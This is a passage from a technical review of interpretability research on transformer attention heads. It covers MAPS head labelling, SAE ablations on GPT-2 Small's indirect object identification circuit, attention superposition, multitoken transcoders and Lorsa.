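No later study has repeated the survey on a larger model with the same method, but several have labelled heads in other ways. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduced MAPS, a method for inferring a head's function from its weights without running the model. MAPS multiplies the token embeddings by the head's OV circuit and then by the matrix that produces logits. This gives each pair of tokens a score for how strongly the head would promote the second token when it attends to the first. A head that maps countries to capitals should have a high score for the pair "France" and "Paris".

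They tested 20 such relations in six models, grouped into knowledge, language, translation, and algorithmic operations such as copying. In most of the models, a head counted as implementing a relation if the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens for at least 15% of the pairs. These are the shares of heads that implemented relations from more than one category, among those that implemented at least one relation.

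| Model | Heads with more than one category |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11% |

These figures are far below 90%, but they don't contradict it, because MAPS can find only the relations on its list, while Kissane's annotator could notice any theme. A head that maps countries to both capitals and languages has only one category here, and a head that completes web addresses has none.

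The table doesn't clearly show that heads become more specialised as models grow, because the two Llama models have the same share despite a ninefold difference in size. Elhelo and Geva think the 8B model's low share may come from its design, in which groups of heads use the same key and value weights. A fixed list of 20 relations could also miss more of what a larger model does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states that heads appear to become less specialised with scale, with polysemanticity increasing because larger models pack more functions into each head. There isn't yet good evidence for either position.

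Ablations in Pythia 12B suggest that only some relations share heads with other tasks. Removing the heads that MAPS had linked to capitals reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero and left accuracy on the control tasks almost unchanged. Removing the heads for comparatives, such as "bigger", reduced accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20%, but also reduced accuracy on the control tasks from 92% to 63%. Shared heads would explain the drop on the control tasks, although removing many heads at once can also damage the model's performance in general.

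Elhelo and Geva also had GPT-4o look for patterns in the strongest token pairs of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. It described a pattern for 62% of the heads. In 80% of the cases they checked, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. This result is further reason not to read the 2024 survey as a failure to interpret 90% of heads, though the models are different and a head with one described pattern may have others.

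Other work casts doubt on giving each head a fixed list of roles. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles to 1,088 heads from their attention on one task, because roles depend on the input. Between 35% and 63% of the heads mainly attended to the first token, which often means that a head is doing little on that text, though it might do more on other text. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) trained adjustable gates on the heads of Llama 3 models to find which ones help with a task, hinder it or make no difference. It found that a head's role depends on what the other heads are doing.

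Some heads may not matter much. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaced attention heads with short computer programs meant to imitate them. In GPT-2, replacing heads with programs gave almost the same benchmark performance as deleting them, until about half of the heads had been replaced or deleted. The 2024 survey weights all 144 heads equally, so its 90% is a share of heads, regardless of how much each one contributes to what attention does in the model.

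The most direct support from a larger model comes from two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. Luger and colleagues found one that connects the two halves of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". It also connects the pieces of long words and attends from one line break to an earlier one to help measure line width. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, so the researchers are fairly confident that it is polysemantic.

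The researchers tentatively suggest that the second head does one thing, which is to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and copy it, although it looked just as varied at first. It picks out the answer to a multiple-choice question, the label in a sentiment task and the next speaker in a dialogue, with a different set of features active in each case. In the residual stream, the "correct answer" feature is nearly perpendicular to other features that mark content as relevant, but the head's key weights map them close together. Someone who saw only ten of the head's output latents, including one about quiz answers and another about dialogue, would probably have counted it as polysemantic.

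## Intervention experiments on the indirect object identification circuit

A latent can have a clear label and still have no effect on the model's predictions. Kissane and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-2 Small uses the directions their SAEs had found. They used indirect object identification, the task for which Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

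### The task and the unexplained signal

In "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", the natural next word is "Mary". John, the repeated name, is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object. Some prompts begin with "John and Mary" and others with "Mary and John", but in the examples here John is always the repeated name. (Researchers call the two templates BABA and ABBA.)

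The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, measured an average of about 3.3 on their version of the task. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 27 times as probable as "John".

Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the circuit roughly as follows.

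1. At the second "John", duplicate-token and induction heads write that this name is a repeat, with information about which earlier name it repeats.
2. S-inhibition heads copy this information to the final position, "to".
3. Name mover heads use it in their queries. They attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary", and raise the logit of "Mary".

The information in step 1 consists of a token signal, which identifies the repeated name as John, and a positional signal, which indicates where the earlier "John" was. Wang, Variengien and colleagues couldn't determine whether the positional signal encodes the name's position in the text, its distance back from the second mention, or something else.

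### Which layers' SAEs preserve the behaviour

An SAE can't help explain a task if it loses the information the task depends on. Kissane and colleagues therefore replaced each layer's attention output with its SAE reconstruction, one layer at a time, and measured the logit difference. They also measured the KL divergence, which reflects how much the replacement changes the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens.

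With the SAEs for layers 1 to 6, the logit difference stayed close to normal. It dropped noticeably with those for layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose with those for the last three layers, but the researchers think these SAEs were damaging the model, because the KL divergence was also fairly high. They suspect, but didn't test, that the late SAEs lack latents for the copy suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name they attend to.

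The layer 0 SAE recovered 99% of the loss on ordinary text, the most of any SAE, but failed this test. The layer 1 SAE passed despite recovering only 78%, but its test was easy because none of the circuit's heads are in layer 1.

The team also replaced several layers at once, grouped by the type of head they contain.

| Heads in the circuit | Layers replaced together | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|
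| Duplicate-token | 0 and 3 | no |
| Previous-token | 2 and 4 | yes |
| Induction | 5 and 6 | yes |
| S-inhibition | 7 and 8 | no |
| Name mover and copy suppression | 9, 10 and 11 | no |

As a result, the researchers couldn't trace the whole circuit from latent to latent. They suggest that the middle layers use general latents such as "this token is a repeat", while the late layers need a separate latent for each name. There would be many of these name latents, each rarely active, so they would be hard for an SAE to learn. The same explanation might apply to layer 0, where Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the duplicate-token heads. Almost all the latents they could interpret on this task stood for particular repeated names.

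### Three latents in layer 5

Layer 5 contains induction heads, and its SAE had passed the test. Kissane and colleagues wrote the layer's output at the second "John" as a sum of latents, a constant and the reconstruction error. Because they kept the error, the model ran exactly as usual until they changed a latent. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the logit difference.

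Hundreds of latents fired at this position on at least one of 100 prompts, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the reconstruction error had a minor effect by comparison. The same three latents stood out when the team used path patching to restrict the change to the values that the S-inhibition heads read, the route expected from the known circuit.

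The top examples suggested that all three latents fire on repeated tokens and depend on an earlier "and". Two matter most in "John and Mary" prompts, and the third matters most in "Mary and John" prompts. The researchers ran the same ablations in layers 3 and 6 without looking for "and", but the latents with the largest effects were similar.

| Layer | Latent | Where the earlier occurrence stood |
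|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7803 | just after "and" or "or" |
| 5 | 7515 and 27535 | just before "and" |
| 5 | 44256 | just after "and" |
| 6 | 17410 | just before "and" (inexact repeats also count) |
| 6 | 13836 | just before "and" (names only) |

Most of these latents aren't specific to names. The layer 3 latent fires on "tablets" after an earlier "or tablet", and on "clots" after "and clotting". Its published label reverses the order, describing a token "previously followed by" a conjunction, when in the examples the conjunction comes first. In an earlier report on the same experiments, *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) call their study of the three layer 5 latents relatively shallow and warn that they may have missed subtleties.

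All three layer 5 latents come mainly from head 5.5, the short-prefix induction head, according to their decoder weights. The team argues that it would have been hard to tell them apart by looking at attention patterns, because the head appears to do induction in both templates.

In the standard account of induction, an induction head at the second "John" attends to the token that followed the first one. That token is "and" in "John and Mary went", but "went" in "Mary and John went". The two latents for "John and Mary" prompts might therefore indicate little more than that head 5.5 is reading from "and". The latent for "Mary and John" prompts can't work that way, because if the head reads from "went", an earlier layer must already have brought information about "and" to that position. DFA by source position on these prompts could check which token the head reads from, and recursive DFA could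 look for the earlier step.

### What removing a latent can establish

Setting latent $i$ to zero subtracts $f_i W_O d_i$ from the layer's output, where $f_i$ is the latent's activation, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $W_O$ the output matrix. If the logit difference then falls, later parts of the model were using something along that direction.

A fall after removing a latent doesn't prove that the latent matches a feature. Suppose the later heads read the positional signal along one direction, and the latent's decoder points 60 degrees away from it. If the latent contributes a vector of length 4, removing it takes away 2 units of the signal. The predictions would change, even though the latent's direction is wrong and half of the signal it carries could belong to another latent.

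The label also needs separate evidence. Removing latent 7515 can show that it helps the model choose "Mary", but the effect would be the same whether the latent stood for "a repeat that came before 'and'" or "a repeat of the first name". The top examples fit the first label better, but they can't rule out a rarer or more general trigger.

A latent can also be important even if removing it has a small effect. If two latents each carry enough of the signal alone, removing either one changes nothing. The circuit also contains backup name mover heads, which can take over when the main ones fail, so ablation can underestimate what a component normally does. The three latents are those with a visible effect when removed alone, so the model may use others as well.

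Ablation also intervenes after the heads have moved the information, so it tests how later layers use a latent at the second "John", but not why head 5.5 attended where it did.

### Testing the role of "and" without SAEs

Kissane and colleagues proposed that the positional signal depends only on whether the repeated name originally came before or after "and". To test this, they used noising, running the model on a normal prompt but replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from an altered prompt. On their scale, unchanged outputs score 100% and zeroed outputs score 0%.

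For the first test, the altered prompts had different random names and added filler text at the start (such as "It was a nice day") and between the two mentions of the repeated name. That name stayed on the same side of "and". 93% of the logit difference remained.

For the second test, the researchers changed only one word, replacing "and" with "alongside". Just 43% remained. They repeated this with five other replacements.

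| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference remaining |
|---|---|
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| alongside | about 43% |
| a comma | 35% |
| besides | 33% |
| including | 29% |

The first result is strong evidence against a signal based on exact positions or on the distance between the two mentions, because the filler changed both. It doesn't show whether the signal depends on the side of "and" or on the order of the names, because the name before "and" is always the first name in these prompts.

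The second test does distinguish between them. If only the order of the names mattered, replacing "and" should have changed almost nothing, since "John alongside Mary" has the same order. Even the mildest replacement, "plus", removed about 32% of the effect, and the average score was 42%, so the result isn't due to one unusually disruptive word.

The differences between replacement words are harder to reconcile with the claim that only which side of "and" a name is on matters. A signal tied strictly to the word "and" should fail about equally with every replacement, but "plus" kept more than twice as much of the effect as "including". Perhaps the model represents a broader notion of two things being joined, which "and" expresses most clearly and "plus" expresses less clearly. Some of the loss might also come from unnatural wording, as in "John including Mary went to the store". An equally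 unnatural change elsewhere in the sentence would show how much of the loss the wording alone causes.

The percentages also don't measure shares of the positional signal, because zeroing the two layers removes everything they write at the second "John", including the information that the name is repeated. With "alongside", some of the remaining 43% could come from that information and some from the order of the names.

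The evidence so far supports a signal that depends heavily on "and", but doesn't show that it depends only on "and". Two further tests would help. One is to take the replacement outputs from a prompt that keeps "and" but puts John on the other side of it. If the signal works as proposed, this should draw the name movers towards the wrong name. The other is to use a text such as "The nurse and John met Mary. John gave a drink to", where John is the first name but follows "and".

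Kissane and colleagues credit Xuyang Ge and colleagues with finding latents related to "and" on this task at about the same time, and Keith Wynroe with similar observations. These findings make it less likely that the latents are an accident of one team's SAEs. Kissane and colleagues describe their own contribution as testing the latents' role causally and ruling out alternatives. They also cite Samuel Marks and colleagues, who used several types of SAE, including attention SAEs, to find circuits made of latents. Marks and colleagues relied on gradient-based patching, while Kissane and colleagues combined direct interventions with DFA.

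### How the signal changes where a later head attends

The positional signal influences which token a name mover head attends to. Kissane and colleagues traced one route for this signal from the layer 5 attention output, through S-inhibition head 8.6, to the query of name mover head 9.9 at the final position. For the key, they examined the second name in the first clause.

If we write the layer 5 output as a sum of attention latents and the residual stream at the second name as a sum of residual-stream latents, this route's part of the attention score (before the softmax) splits into one term for each pair:

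$$f_a\, f_r\, \big(W_Q M d_a\big) \cdot \big(W_K d_r\big).$$

Here $a$ is an attention latent and $r$ is a residual-stream latent, each with activation $f$ and decoder direction $d$. The matrix $M$ applies layer 5's output matrix and then head 8.6's value and output weights, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to head 9.9. The formula leaves out the LayerNorm scales, which the researchers recorded and applied. The result is a lookup table of how much each kind of information about the repeated name makes head 9.9 attend to each kind of name.

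Only eight pairs, combining four attention latents with two residual-stream latents, explained 62% of the variance in the table's entries over 100 prompts. Three of the attention latents are the ones from the ablations. The fourth, 3047, fires on a repeated token that earlier followed "and", and it hadn't stood out when the team removed latents one at a time. Both residual-stream latents appear to fire on names that come after "and".

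The effect of these pairs depends on the template.

| First clause | Information about the repeated "John" | Name after "and" | Effect on attention to that name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | came before "and" | Mary | increases |
| "Mary and John" | came after "and" | John | decreases |

Both effects help the model predict "Mary". Head 8.6 directs attention towards the indirect object in the first case and away from the repeated name in the second. Only the second effect is expected of an S-inhibition head, so the name describes only part of what the head does.

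Layer 5's heads move information about an earlier "and" to the second "John", head 8.6 moves it to the end of the text, and head 9.9 uses it to select which token to attend to. The layer 5 latent is useful mainly because it helps determine where the model attends next. It could therefore be essential to the answer even if its decoder direction has little direct effect on the logits.

The result covers one layer, one S-inhibition head and one name mover, and the analysis breaks down the score rather than intervening on the model. Entries involving at least one reconstruction error explained about 15% of the variance, so the SAEs captured most of the route but not all of it. The eight pairs also don't explain how head 8.6 comes to attend to the second "John", because the formula takes that step as given.

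### Comparing SAEs with dictionaries made from known answers

The "and" experiments started from the latents the SAE had learned. Makelov and colleagues instead started from the properties the task is known to require and tested how well SAEs capture them. Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two teams weren't fully independent.

They described every prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they computed a supervised feature, meaning a direction found with the help of labels. For "the subject is John", it is the average activation over prompts where John is the subject, minus the average over all prompts. An activation on a prompt $p$ is then approximately

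$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{subject}} + u_{\text{order}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall average and each $u$ is the vector for that prompt's value of the attribute. To turn John into Bob, a researcher subtracts John's vector and adds Bob's.

The researchers used 20,000 prompts to compute these vectors for the queries, keys, values and z vectors of the 26 heads in the circuit, then checked them on 5,000 other prompts. The approximation was poor when they instead used the first, second and third names as the attributes describing each prompt.

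They compared the supervised features with SAEs trained on each head separately. Some of these SAEs were trained only on prompts for this task ("task SAEs"), and the others on ordinary web text. The comparison had three parts.

- **Reconstruction.** Does the model still do the task when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and does it fail when only the reconstruction error remains?
- **Control.** Can a researcher change one attribute by removing one latent and adding another? An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as it would with the real activation from the changed prompt.
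- **Interpretation.** Do the latents fire on prompts that share an attribute value, or some simple combination of values?

An SAE could pass the control test without separating the attributes if it assigned one latent to each combination of names and order. Swapping one latent for another would then produce a perfect edit by replacing the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

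Ordinary task SAEs did well on reconstruction but were much worse than the supervised features on control. Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised features, mainly when the researchers could choose the best latents for each edit regardless of their labels. Control was significantly worse when the researchers froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, so training had found useful directions.

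In the first version of the study, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) concluded that SAEs were worse than supervised features at controlling the model. The newer SAE designs changed that conclusion, but only for SAEs trained on the task's own prompts. SAEs trained on web text did worse on both reconstruction and control, and in some places even swapping 32 latents failed to make the intended edit. This matters because researchers usually want SAEs for texts they haven't prepared in advance.

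Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on ordinary text and succeeded in layers 5 and 6, so differences between the SAEs may explain Makelov and colleagues' poor reconstructions. Makelov and colleagues used 8,192 latents for each head, and between 20% and 90% of them were dead. Kissane and colleagues' 2024 layer 5 SAE had 49,152 latents for the whole layer. Makelov and colleagues say they didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, so their result probably doesn't show the limit of what SAEs trained on general text can do.

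The method also worked on a second task that depends on attention. In "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 15. The researchers swapped two latents in the outputs of seven heads and compared the model's predictions with those produced by the real activations from a prompt with a different year. The predictions matched 90% of the time, compared with 38% without the edit. The SAEs were again task SAEs, trained on a narrow set of prompts.

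### What the per-head SAEs found and missed

The latents from the web-text SAEs mostly agreed with the known roles of the heads and added some detail. The name movers' values mainly contained the name at the attended position, while their keys contained the name's place in the sentence, either alone or together with the name. Their queries seemed to contain only information about the order of the names. This fits the lookup table, in which a clue about the repeated name and a clue about position together determine where the head attends.

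The two studies' findings don't match exactly for head 5.5. Makelov and colleagues found that its latents signalled that the indirect object came first, as in "Mary and John" prompts, while Kissane and colleagues traced latents for both templates to this head. Makelov's team trained an SAE on the head alone and Kissane's trained one on the whole layer, which might explain the difference.

The supervised features don't show whether the model tracks "and" or the order of the names. All three of Makelov and colleagues' templates join the names with "and", so the two properties always change together, and their "order" vector would work equally well in either case. Successfully controlling the model with a supervised feature therefore doesn't show that the model uses the attribute the researchers chose.

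SAEs can also miss an attribute that the model uses. The query of name mover head 10.0 contains both the indirect object's name and the subject's name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across many training settings, the SAEs found reasonably good latents for up to 85% of names as indirect objects, but for at most about 10% of names as subjects. The vectors for indirect objects are only slightly longer on average. When the researchers shrank the indirect object vectors, the SAEs found more latents for subjects, so a feature's size seems to affect whether an SAE learns it, even among features that matter equally to the model.

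In the same query, the SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no clear meaning. Removing one of them would reveal little about how much the order matters, because the others would still carry it on most prompts. The team got similar latents from different random starts and different training data, so the split wasn't just noise from one training run.

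The label for a latent can depend heavily on the prompts, as it did for one latent in the output of name mover head 9.9. On the task, this latent was best described as firing when the indirect object was one of 23 names, including Elijah, Emily and Ethan but also Dave and Keith. On web text, it fired just before words starting with "E", and DFA traced it to earlier tokens that also started with "E". Its decoder direction raised the logits of such words. The list of names described its firing on the task well, but the web text suggested a simpler rule for what the head was copying.

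## Comparisons with dictionaries that learn the attention step too

An attention-output SAE receives the heads' combined output, so each of its latents is a direction at the destination. A researcher traces the source positions only afterwards, by running DFA. Other methods jointly learn what the heads move and how they move it. If those methods describe an attention layer with fewer or clearer units, that is a reason to think the right unit is a direction together with its routing.

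The two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small can copy the same word but require matches of different lengths. If both write the same direction, an SAE can describe them with a single latent for "'City' is next", while a method that counts routing as part of the unit would need two units.

### Attention superposition

The case for including routing began with the hypothesis of attention superposition, which Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Under this hypothesis, a unit of attention computation is spread over several heads, and each head takes part in several units. They call this unit an "attentional feature". It is a relation between a pair of tokens, and it corresponds to a weighted combination of the heads that attend from one to the other.

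The researchers tested the idea on skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. Some skip-trigrams clash, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which a single head can't distinguish. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which some clashing skip-trigrams appeared unusually often. When these skip-trigrams outnumbered the heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

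Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that they now understood a simpler version of the model, and that it was less exotic than they had thought. Two heads are enough for many clashing skip-trigrams. In the "keep" example, the heads work as follows.

1. One head always attends to the current token. At "in" it raises the logit of "mind", and at "at" it raises the logit of "bay", as if "keep" had appeared.
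2. The other head attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then writes nothing. If there is no "keep", it attends to the current token and cancels the output of its partner.

If the boost to "mind" is 5, the total is 5 + 0 = 5 with "keep" in the text and 5 − 5 = 0 without it. The division between heads is less neat in trained models, where each head implements a share of the skip-trigrams. Still, the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best name for their finding, because two heads that jointly compute a conditional aren't storing more units than they have room for.

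A similar argument took place over a toy model from outside Anthropic. The LessWrong post *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes a task in which the answer depends on two earlier tokens. The model's two heads learned to rank the possible tokens in opposite orders, so together they attended to both. The ranking also carries information, because if a head attends to its third-ranked token, the first two can't be in the text, and the head can leave out answers that involve them. A commenter pointed out that one head with at least four dimensions could solve the task alone, and that an algorithm spread over several heads may just be one that researchers don't understand yet. One author largely agreed, but noted that two heads with a single dimension each also solve the task, and that this case does seem to depend on interference between the heads.

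Jermyn, Olah and Conerly revisited the question in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) with a model that looks more like ordinary superposition. They generated data from five attention units, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and trained a mixing matrix to compress the five into two heads. When the OV circuits were sparse, the five units formed a regular geometric pattern, much as features do in toy models of ordinary superposition. This mostly didn't happen when the circuits were dense. The experiment shows that heads can hold more units than there are heads, but not that language models do this, because the researchers put the five units into the data themselves.

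The evidence for attention superposition in real models includes SAE latents that draw on several heads, such as the latent for questions starting with "Which". He et al. count these latents as evidence provided that an SAE latent stands for a single meaningful direction. Under that assumption, "we are in a 'Which' question" is one unit that the model computes with three heads.

The other interpretation is that the three heads do separate jobs and happen to write similar information. The sparsity penalty would favor merging them in an SAE, because it is lower for one latent than for three that always fire together. The heads behaved differently when a text contained two "Which" tokens, which fits separate jobs slightly better, though parts of a single unit could also differ in this way. The attention output alone can't distinguish the two interpretations, since the SAE would learn much the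 same latent in both cases.

### Multitoken transcoders

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns the source side as well. The researchers ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Their multitoken transcoder (MTC) reads the residual stream at every position before an attention layer and predicts the layer's output at every position. It can also predict the whole residual stream after the layer, including the MLP's contribution. The calculation has three steps.

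1. **Encode at the source.** Each unit $i$ has an encoder, as in an SAE, that gives it an activation $g_i(s)$ at every source position $s$.
2. **Move to the destination.** Each unit has a list of numbers $\lambda_{i,h}$, one per original head, called its head loading vector. These numbers mix the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for that unit, which carries its activations to the destination $t$:

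$$m_i(t) = \sum_s \Big(\sum_h \lambda_{i,h}\, A_h(t,s)\Big)\, g_i(s).$$

3. **Decode at the destination.** The prediction is the sum of $m_i(t)\, d_i$ over all units, where $d_i$ is the unit's decoder direction.

Suppose a unit for "board" has an activation of 10 at an earlier "board" and loadings of 0.7 and 0.3 on two heads. If the heads give that position attention weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the unit's attention weight there is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the position contributes 10 × 0.68 = 6.8 at the destination. The researchers also add an artificial head that always reads from the current position, so that a unit can represent local computation.

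The formula resembles the one for DFA, where a latent's pre-activation is also a sum over heads and sources. An SAE latent can read something different through each head, and its threshold applies only after the sum at the destination, whereas an MTC unit reads the same thing through every head and applies its threshold at the source. The MTC unit's loadings are also the same for every text, so a researcher can look up which heads it uses without running the model.

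Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 units on an 18-layer model. One unit attends to whatever is surprising in a text, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s or the first line of code that breaks a repeating pattern. Induction units rely mainly on the known induction heads, and many have almost identical loadings.

Another common type has a positive loading on the current token and a negative one on the previous token. The researchers don't know what these units are for but suggest that they may detect edges. If the source activation is 1 throughout a passage and 0 elsewhere, the difference is 1 at the first token of the passage, 0 at the rest of its tokens and −1 at the first token after it. A single SAE latent can't produce this pattern, because its activation can't be negative.

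### How much the heads share

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each unit could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active units. Its units also looked worse on inspection, because they more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers say these results moderately increased their confidence that attention superposition occurs.

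"Moderate" seems right, because the result is good evidence mainly for one part of the hypothesis, that units draw on several heads. If two heads do the same job in parallel and write the same direction, an ordinary MTC can describe both with one unit, while the one-head version needs two, so L0 doubles even though neither head is doing anything else. The claim that each head also contributes to several units rests more on other work, such as the survey of GPT-2 Small, in which most heads had unrelated top latents.

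A separate set of experiments tested whether the information attention moves is tied to the route it takes. Learning both together should give better units if certain information always travels by certain routes. If a model could send any information along any route, joint learning should have little advantage over learning the information with an ordinary SAE and studying the routes separately.

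For each text, the researchers passed each SAE latent through the single head that moved it most, then compared the results with MTC units. The MTC units looked somewhat cleaner. The comparison is hard to interpret because restricting each latent to one head handicaps the SAE, but choosing a new head for every text helps it.

In a more controlled test, they alternated between training an SAE and a one-head MTC decoder on the same texts. The decoder used the SAE's encoder but couldn't influence it, so attention played no part in which units the encoder learned. Many of these units attended too broadly or responded to unrelated things, and they were much harder to interpret than those of an ordinary one-head MTC. Reconstruction was somewhat better when very few units were active, but similar or substantially worse otherwise.

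Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the two are probably coupled. Some gap is unsurprising, though, because an encoder trained for a task should beat one trained for something else. The decline in interpretability is stronger evidence, since neither version was trained to be interpretable. The SAE in this test also reconstructed the layer's input. An attention-output SAE encodes information that the heads have already selected and moved, so the result doesn't show that the latents of an attention-output SAE would do as badly.

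The loadings are also relevant to whether induction is one unit or thousands. An MTC unit can move only one direction, so a head that copies any word would appear as a large cluster of units with the same loadings, one for each kind of content. A skip-trigram would appear as a single unit or a small cluster. The researchers expected many small clusters and a few large ones, but found a smooth range of sizes. There may therefore be no natural boundary between a general rule such as "copy the next word" and a specific one such as "copy 'board'", in which case the number of units depends partly on where one draws the boundary.

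### Sharing between layers

If several heads in one layer can share a unit, heads in different layers might too. Jermyn and colleagues tested this with attention value SAEs, which reconstruct the concatenated value vectors of many heads. They chose layers 4 and 10 because these had the clearest induction heads, and trained one SAE on each layer and one on both together. At the same error, the joint SAE had roughly half the combined L0 of the two separate SAEs. They regard this as significant evidence that attention representations span layers.

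At least part of the saving has a simpler explanation. A head computes its value vectors from the residual stream, which carries much of its content unchanged from one layer to the next. If "this token is a name" is present at both layers, separate SAEs must represent it twice, while a joint SAE can represent it once. Perfect sharing would halve L0, even if the heads in the two layers used the information for unrelated purposes.

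The comparison also depends on how the researchers combined the two separate errors. They added the normalised errors and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If a normalised error is a share of the variance, two equal errors should be averaged, and this formula makes the separate SAEs look about 40% worse than averaging would. The formula would be fair under some other normalisations.

### Anthropic's view of attention-output SAEs

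Jermyn and colleagues also trained attention-output SAEs. They found the latents broadly interpretable and saw induction and successor latents, as Kissane and colleagues had. They generally prefer MTCs because of differences between the two designs.

An MTC unit's head loadings are fixed, whereas DFA might attribute an SAE latent to one head on one text and another head on the next. An SAE latent also has an activation only at the destination, while an MTC unit has one at the source too. DFA only partly makes up for this, because it doesn't provide a source-side unit that a researcher could look up across a million texts to learn what source information the latent tends to depend on.

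An SAE is more convenient to train than an MTC because researchers can train it on one position at a time, in any order. An MTC needs whole texts because it moves activations between positions.

The team also tried the SAEs in practice by adding them to attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* introduced these graphs, which show how interpretable units influence one another and the output on one prompt. The units come from a replacement model, a copy of the language model in which cross-layer transcoders replace the MLPs. In the original graphs, a link between two units sums all the paths through attention heads in the layers between them. Attention-output latents break such a link into steps, each at a known layer and position.

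The attention latents helped only moderately, and less than the researchers had expected, because they often resembled units already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. If the graph has a unit for "Texas" at an early position and another at the end, a "Texas" latent in between adds a location but little understanding. The more interesting question is often why the model attended to that word. Jermyn and colleagues note that attention-output SAEs don't help answer it, and neither do MTCs, which take the original attention patterns as given.

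### Lorsa: thousands of small attention heads

A more ambitious approach replaces the whole attention layer, including its queries and keys, with a larger and sparser one. Before turning to MTCs, Anthropic's team tried this by training a layer with many heads to imitate an original layer, with a penalty that favoured simple QK and OV circuits. Some heads implemented single skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results stayed messy. The researchers blame difficulties in training and say they had no clear metric for comparing attempts.

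He and colleagues made a version of this work with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. A Lorsa head computes an attention pattern from queries and keys in the usual way, but its value at each source is a single number, $v(s) = w_V \cdot x_s$. Its activation at the destination is

$$z(t) = \sum_s A(t,s)\, v(s),$$

and it writes $z(t)$ times one fixed direction. At every position, Lorsa keeps only the heads with the largest activations and discards the rest, like a TopK SAE. Training minimises the difference between Lorsa's output and that of the original layer.

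| | Original heads | Lorsa heads | Separate sets of query and key weights | Lorsa heads active per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, per layer | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, per layer | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

As the table shows, Lorsa heads share query and key weights in groups of 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the heads in a group have the same attention pattern. He and colleagues would have preferred small, independent query and key weights for every head, but reconstruction got much worse when they made the queries and keys smaller than the original model's. They note that a group is almost the same as an original head with a sparsity constraint on its output. Some groups contain related heads, and others have no clear theme.

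The three methods therefore define a unit differently.

| | Reads from | Routing | Active or inactive at |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | the attention output at the destination | not part of the unit | the destination |
| MTC unit | the residual stream at each source | a fixed mix of the original heads' patterns | the source |
| Lorsa head | the residual stream at every position | a learned pattern, shared with other Lorsa heads | the destination |

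The last column gives a reason not to compare L0 across the methods. An MTC unit that is active on one pet word counts once and can influence every later position, while an SAE latent about pets counts again at each position where it fires.

One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you". Its value weights read from the tokens "you" and "your". Its keys respond to facts such as "the previous token is 'thank'", and its queries respond to the matching fact about the current token. The "board" latent is similar, but its SAE weights cover only what the head copied, while the Lorsa head's weights also include the matching condition.

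He and colleagues also found Lorsa versions of successor, name mover and copy suppression heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found heads that follow a topic such as the presidency through a text, much as the pets latent does. Some of the clearest examples come from arithmetic. On "36+62=", three heads read the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper adds "subtoken" induction heads, which work on characters instead of whole tokens.

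### Lorsa against SAEs

To compare interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe Lorsa heads and SAE latents from the texts that activated them most, then predict their activations on other texts from the description alone. They did the same for source contributions, using DFA for the SAE. Running both tests on each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M gave 24 comparisons, each with about 100 heads and 100 latents. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no clear difference.

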